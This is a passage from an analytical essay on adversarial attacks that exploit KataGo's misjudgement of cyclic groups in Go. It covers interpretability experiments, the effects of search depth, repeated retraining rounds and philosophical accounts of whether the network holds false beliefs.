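In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) ran a similar experiment on ladders in Leela Zero. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed by one stone, a *ladder breaker* that lets the defender escape. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40 percent without this stone and about 3 percent with it.

Du then ran the network on the board without the breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the board with the breaker. Copying a single channel in the first five layers produced 79.9 percent of the full effect, measured in log-probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7 percent. Leela Zero's judgement of whether a ladder works thus depends heavily on one early channel.

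The channel has a large effect on how the network judges ladders, but its meaning is still unclear. It stayed almost the same when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, so it can't simply mean "this ladder fails".

The same method would work for rings. Researchers could run KataGo on a closed loop while copying in the layer-26 channels from the broken loop. If the owner's estimated chance of winning fell sharply, those channels would be part of how the error reaches the output. Repeating this at earlier layers would show where the error first appears. Random edits of the same size would provide a baseline, since any large disturbance might change the estimate.

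The published pairs would be enough to test the estimate, but testing the choice of move requires rings that their owners can still save, such as those in the last-chance positions that Pelrine identified. If copying in the activations from a broken loop made KataGo defend, the activations they replaced would help explain why it normally doesn't.

Copying activations from another board shows what the network would do in the state it has on that board. Harding warns that this isn't necessarily a correction, because that state might also be wrong. This worry is smaller here, because KataGo judges the broken loops correctly, but the copied state might mean "there is no loop" rather than "this group is doomed". To tell which, researchers could copy activations between positions with the same loop but different numbers of liberties, so that one ring is safe and the other is doomed. They could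 also copy a ring's activations into a position with an ordinary dead group. If KataGo then treated that group as safe, its later layers would be using the state as a sign of safety more generally.

In a comment on Du's study, Wu recommended starting with eyes instead of liberties. The network only has to count eyes up to two, and a group with two eyes almost always lives, whatever else is on the board. Liberties are harder to interpret because strong players care about how many moves a capture would take. A group with two liberties might take three moves to capture if the attacker first has to connect some stones. Wu's tests suggest that KataGo makes the same mistake with eyes, so a probe for eyes might find the mistake more easily.

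Du chose Leela Zero because KataGo's input already contains the answers to many ladders. Leela Zero may also be easier to use for studying rings, since its input doesn't mark liberties. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Du called the cyclic attack an obvious problem for this kind of research and thought a rough explanation was probably not hard to find. But a group that had studied a related question about counting liberties had made little progress.

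### When the estimate finally changes

Wang and colleagues found that in the games KataGo loses to the adversary, it often stays confident of winning until one move before its ring is captured. Its prediction error stays high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end of the game. In one randomly selected game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

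KataGo's estimate usually changes too late to save the group. In one of Pelrine's wins against JBXKata005, the program played on for nearly 40 moves after its ring could no longer be saved, and resigned only when Pelrine captured the ring. This change doesn't require KataGo to evaluate the ring correctly, because the ring is no longer on the board once the search looks past the capture.

With more visits, KataGo can find the danger earlier. Besides the ten last-chance positions described above, the researchers tested six more in which the trap closed within three moves.

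| Visits | Ten positions from lost games: winning move ranked first | Six positions three moves from capture: winning move ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo needed more than a million visits to solve the last of the six short traps, and solved it with 2.5 million. More visits didn't always improve its choice of move. In one of the ten positions, it ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, a move that only delayed the decision at 100,000, and a winning move again at 250,000.

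Because the fixed positions already contain a ring, KataGo can't do better on them simply by making fewer rings. In full games, a program with more search might win more often that way, without judging rings any better. The researchers compare this to someone who avoids poisonous mushrooms because they dislike all mushrooms. The test used few positions, however, and Pelrine chose ones in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear.

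The search needs so many visits partly because the network guides it away from the capture. If the network rates all the attacker's moves as equally hopeless, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. For example, if each attacking move has a probability of 1 percent and the owner always plays the expected reply, reaching the position after two attacking moves takes about 10,000 visits. Three attacking moves take about a million, and four about 100 million.

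Finding the capture once isn't enough either, because the search averages its estimates. Suppose it evaluates 1,000 positions after a move, and gives the ring's owner a 99 percent chance of winning in 990 of them and a 1 percent chance in the ten where the ring is captured. The average is still about 98 percent, yet a single capture that the owner can't prevent is enough to lose the ring. The average becomes accurate only as more of the search's visits go to the capturing line.

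A search that ends in proven results can overrule the network more decisively. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that treats a problem as solved only when it has proved that the defender can make a group unconditionally alive, whatever the attacker plays. In one problem, the estimates from the program's neural network were inaccurate for the first two moves of the solution and correct only after the third. In another, the network favoured a move that led to a longer solution, and one version of the solver spent about 300,000 simulations on that move before solving the problem with a different one. The network also misjudged rare patterns. These problems don't involve large rings, and the network is much smaller than KataGo's, but they show how search can reach the right answer despite a misleading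 network.

KataGo's search can usually only check the network's estimates against each other, which helps when later positions are easier to evaluate. It detects errors in a limited sense, because conflicting estimates can change its choice of move. But it gives no special weight to a line that proves an estimate wrong.

### The network or the whole program

When more search makes KataGo defend its ring, the network's own estimate for the position doesn't change, so the search hasn't necessarily corrected a false belief. The Müller-Lyer illusion is similar. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. In this comparison, the network's verdict is like the misleading appearance, which can be false without being a belief, and the search is like measuring.

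One could also say that the search forms a new belief, because its final estimate combines results from many positions rather than just revising the network's first estimate. During training, a search that finds the defence can correct the network, but in a match the network's false estimate can remain alongside the search's true one. Whether we call this a correction or a new belief makes little difference to which state is false.

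Another option is to attribute beliefs only to the whole program, since the whole program chooses the moves. Harding's tests can't rule this out, because they concern what parts of a system represent. On this view, what KataGo believes depends on how much it searches. This isn't absurd, since a player may believe something after a minute's thought that they would reject after an hour's.

Whether beliefs are attributed to the network or to the whole program matters most when search succeeds. The network may then misjudge a ring that the whole program handles correctly, so saying without qualification that KataGo believes the ring is safe would be misleading. But when KataGo plays without search, or still chooses a losing move even after a billion visits, search doesn't correct the network's error. In those cases, the misjudgement remains even if beliefs are attributed only to the whole program.

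## What retraining shows about the content of the error

KataGo's self-play training has included positions with cyclic groups since December 2022. How much this training helps with other kinds of cyclic group is evidence about the original mistake. If KataGo evaluated every group by one rule that fails on cyclic groups, and training replaced that rule, KataGo should also improve on kinds that were not in its training. If it relies on many separate heuristics, training on one kind should do little for the others.

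If retraining improved KataGo's judgement of unfamiliar rings, that would be evidence that its errors come from a single rule. A lack of improvement wouldn't show that there is no such rule, because training can leave a rule in place and add exceptions to it. The child described earlier, who calls every odd number prime, may learn that 9 and 15 are not prime and still get 21 wrong.

### Repairs and new attacks

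At first, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Tseng and colleagues describe how Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The training came to include these too, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

After two months, Wu reported that the network's move probabilities and win estimates had changed dramatically in many of these positions. They were still improving, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn. By May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's website.

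Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this improved network, and the adversary won 188 of 400 games. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Tseng and colleagues did the same against two later networks.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Win rate of the adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
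| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversary that beat the December 2023 network nearly always made the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect that fewer kinds of ring still worked, so the adversary had to be more exact. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3 percent against the May 2024 network. This repair took effect faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps to have a large effect.

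Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a bigger, oblong ring. It was made by further training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. This extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training.

Each row in the table depends on how well one adversary's training went, so the rising win rates don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The big-ring adversary won 35 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did. KataGo was already weak against big rings before the February repair, and the repair didn't remove that weakness. This doesn't fit the earlier suggestion that KataGo forgets how to handle one kind of ring as it learns to handle another.

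Games by Pelrine, the team's Go expert, suggest that the training carried over to some extent. The website's page *Positional adversarial training* records that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the first of these newer attacks, although that network had not yet trained on positions from it. In some of the failed attempts, KataGo detected the danger in time. Pelrine finally won by making the last threat to the ring look like an ordinary capture of some stones attached to it. The big-ring attack was much easier and worked on the third attempt, with the same network using eight times as many visits.

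The May 2024 network is the newest with a published test against a cyclic adversary. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks that month, but the researchers would have had to adapt their software to run them. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that KataGo's 2026 transformer networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for cyclic groups.

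### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Rings made up a tiny part of KataGo's training, so Tseng and colleagues tried a much larger share. They retrained the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten, with 18 percent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated both steps until they had nine victims and nine new adversaries.

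Using 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it trained on. It also still beat the earlier adversaries, probably because games from every previous round stayed in its training data. Forgetting therefore can't explain why new attacks kept working.

All nine adversaries captured rings, but in different ways. The first led the victim to build a ring with an eye around a small living group. The second put a very large group inside the ring. The seventh and eighth used inside groups with kos, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones. The researchers trained two further adversaries against only the final victim.

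| Adversary | Victim's visits | Win rate against the final victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Trained from a version that did not yet capture rings | 512 | 81% |
| Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Trained from the original cyclic adversary | 512 | 91% |
| Same | 4,096 | 5% |

The low win rates at 4,096 visits may mean that the victim's defence carried over to new attacks, at least when it could search. But they may also reflect chance in how the two adversaries learned. Like these two, the ninth adversary never trained against more than 512 visits, yet its attack works against far more. The original adversary also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat deep search.

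One of the two extra attacks shows that a good habit can contribute to losing a ring. The adversary lets the victim build a ring that includes *bamboo joints*, where two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner connects on the other, so the joint is normally secure. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. The victim connects, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing some of the many adversary stones that were down to their last liberty.

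Repeated training also seems to have made KataGo weaker. The final victim lost 66 percent of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits. Training may have added crude exceptions, since replacing a false rule with a true one shouldn't make a player weaker. But the researchers had also switched off several parts of KataGo's usual training to keep the experiment simple, which could explain the loss of strength.

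### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. It won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and it depends on the rule that no move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the board.

In this attack, KataGo has a single stone in a small space next to one of the adversary's dead groups. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone there, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but that would recreate the board position from before it added the second stone, and the rule against repeating positions forbids this. The adversary then has time to make a second eye, which saves its dead group.

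KataGo's input marks every move that the repetition rule currently forbids. But when KataGo offers the gift, the recapture isn't yet forbidden, so the network has to predict that it will be. Wu found that the network's outputs in such positions didn't vary when he changed the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network generalised from similar shapes in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes them harmless.

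The gift attack is therefore almost the reverse of the cyclic attack. In the gift positions, the network's estimate stays the same when a rule that decides the game changes, whereas in Wang and colleagues' minimal pairs with dead rings, it changes a great deal when an edit that barely matters closes the loop. The gift error looks like a missing representation, because nothing in the network's outputs depends on which rule applies, while the cyclic error looks more like a misreading of something the network does respond to.

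The two errors also differ in depth. The gift attack involves only two or three moves, so search finds the problem fairly easily. Pelrine made the attack work against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. After the February 2024 repair, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the May 2024 network. This doesn't prove that the repair covers every gift position, since nobody appears to have trained a new gift adversary against the repaired network.

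### How much one more attack proves

Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the victims learned about one kind of ring does not "generalize smoothly" to others. Yet one easily stated correction works against all the cyclic attacks they illustrate: capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring.

Wu, who gave the researchers feedback on a draft, doesn't think the particular ring that an adversary settles on means very much. Rings differ in many ways that affect how to play:

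- The ring may have no eye, a small eye or a large one.
- Its stones may be solidly connected or have gaps.
- The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled.
- The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, making eyes, or both.

These four differences give 54 combinations, before counting the size of the ring, the liberties of each group or any kos. An adversary that finds one combination KataGo misjudges gains little by finding another. Wu adds that ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and that some are hard even for professionals. KataGo learns those races because they are common in self-play, whereas rings are rare.

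Wu's reply weakens any argument based on which ring an adversary uses, but he doesn't dispute that the repairs carry over poorly. He thinks KataGo generalises too little from ordinary races to races with rings, though he disputes how surprising this should be. A human who counts liberties one by one can use the same method for all 54 combinations, but a network that has learned typical patterns may need examples of many of them.

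Wu's point also shows that testing with a new adversary can reveal that some weakness remains, but can't measure how much of the original weakness a repair has removed. If a repair fixed 50 of the 54 combinations, a new adversary could train until it found one of the other four, and it might then win as often as if the repair had fixed only one combination.

A better test would use rings that nobody chose for their ability to beat KataGo. Researchers could make positions of all 54 kinds, train KataGo on half of them, and measure its errors on the other half before and after training. They should include safe rings as well as doomed ones, because a network that learned to rate all rings as less safe would also do better on the doomed ones. No such test appears to have been published.

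Even the adversary that started from a version with no cyclic strategy learned to capture rings. This suggests that rings are a real category of error for KataGo and not just where the researchers happened to look. It doesn't show that one rule causes all the errors, because a shortage of examples would leave many separate habits for rings poorly trained. KataGo might then underrate some rings and overrate others. Adversaries would mainly find the overrated ones, since a player who is far ahead can usually defend an underrated ring unnecessarily and still win.

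### Whether KataGo learned the human concept

Wu proposed his account of liberty counting in an online discussion that began with a post about much the same question. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes liberties and living and dead groups as fundamental parts of a game with few concepts, and its author had been certain that strong programs would learn them robustly. The attack therefore seemed to be evidence against the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because the world favours those concepts over slight variations on them.

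A commenter made the argument more precise by saying that if the concept of a liberty is natural in this sense, learners should be drawn to it and away from close variants. KataGo instead seems to have learned such a variant, which agrees with the real concept almost everywhere in normal play. Others disagreed. One thought it still fair to say that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that making it more robust would bring it closer. Another saw adversarial play as a further stage of the same process, in which an opponent exposes the remaining errors in a concept.

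One could also dispute which concept is simpler. If a learner favours what is easy to compute, the stone-to-stone sum described earlier may be the more natural concept for a network, while the set of distinct liberties is more natural for a person, who can point at each liberty once.

The post raised two possibilities for further research to distinguish. KataGo might almost have the human concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or there might be "a huge field of miscalibrations" with a new exploit after every repair. The results since then are closer to the second possibility, but most of the reliable exploits belong to one family. If learners had a strong tendency to arrive at the human concept, KataGo should have found it after seeing a moderate number of rings. It did not find it in nine rounds of training with many such games, which counts against a strong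 version of the hypothesis. A weaker version is still consistent with the results, because KataGo's judgements agree with the human concept for nearly all groups and came to agree for more rings as training continued.

### Correction or a change of meaning

A false belief about one ring doesn't have to come from a false belief about rings in general. On success semantics, the content that best fits KataGo's neglect is that *this group needs no move*. A person can make that mistake about one ring, be corrected, and make it again about the next. So KataGo could have been wrong about each ring even though the repairs didn't carry over, but their failure to do so is evidence against KataGo having a general theory of rings.

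The pattern of repair matters more on Dennett's view, which ties belief to successful prediction. An attacker could assume that the 2022 network would treat almost any large ring as safe, but that assumption failed in many of Pelrine's attempts against the December 2023 network. If an attacker has to know the exact shape inside the ring to predict KataGo's play, a list of shapes is more useful than a description of what KataGo believes.

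On Neander's version of teleosemantics, retraining can give the network a function it may have lacked in 2022: telling safe rings from doomed ones. Once games that start from rings have changed the weights, training has to some extent selected the later networks for making this distinction. Their mistakes about similar rings are therefore clearer failures of function than the original mistake was. But the retraining happened after that mistake, so it can't show that the 2022 network was misrepresenting anything.

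On the proxy view, training could repair the error in two ways. If the network has a state that means "many routes", training could stop that state from counting the same liberties twice, or it could leave the count unchanged and stop later layers from using it around certain rings. The second repair would probably stay local, because the later layers would have to learn when the count is unreliable. The results fit this second repair well, but they also fit a network that has no such count and was trained on too few examples.

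If the first kind of repair stops a state from being active for doomed rings, training may have corrected the state's errors, or it may have given the state a different content. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high measures weight both before and after someone adjusts it, so the adjustment is a correction. If someone instead converts the scale to measure how hard a person can push, that isn't a correction, because the old readings weren't mistakes about pushing.

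Whether retraining corrected a false belief in KataGo depends on what the relevant internal state meant before. If it meant that a group was safe, retraining made it more accurate. If it meant that a group had many routes, it was already accurate, and retraining changed its meaning. The same change in the weights fits both descriptions, so better play after retraining can't by itself show that the earlier state was false.

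The series of nine victims gives some reason to think that retraining corrected an error rather than changed what the state meant. Someone who wants to avoid attributing any error could say that each victim's state meant "alive, or a ring of a kind not yet covered in training". This is the disjunction problem again, but now the content has to change in every round. It is simpler to say that the state was about safety throughout and that training removed some of its errors. But this argument assumes that one state persisted through all nine rounds, which nobody has checked.

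Researchers could check by training a probe on a retrained network to distinguish safe groups from doomed ones, using only groups without loops, and then applying it to rings that the network now evaluates correctly. If the probe also classifies the doomed rings as doomed, the network probably uses one state for both kinds of group, and the change can reasonably be called a correction. If the probe still classifies them as safe, the old error remains inside the network and later computation overrides it. Wang and colleagues' finding that retrained networks diverge from the others mainly after layer 21 is consistent with both outcomes, because either kind of repair could begin there.
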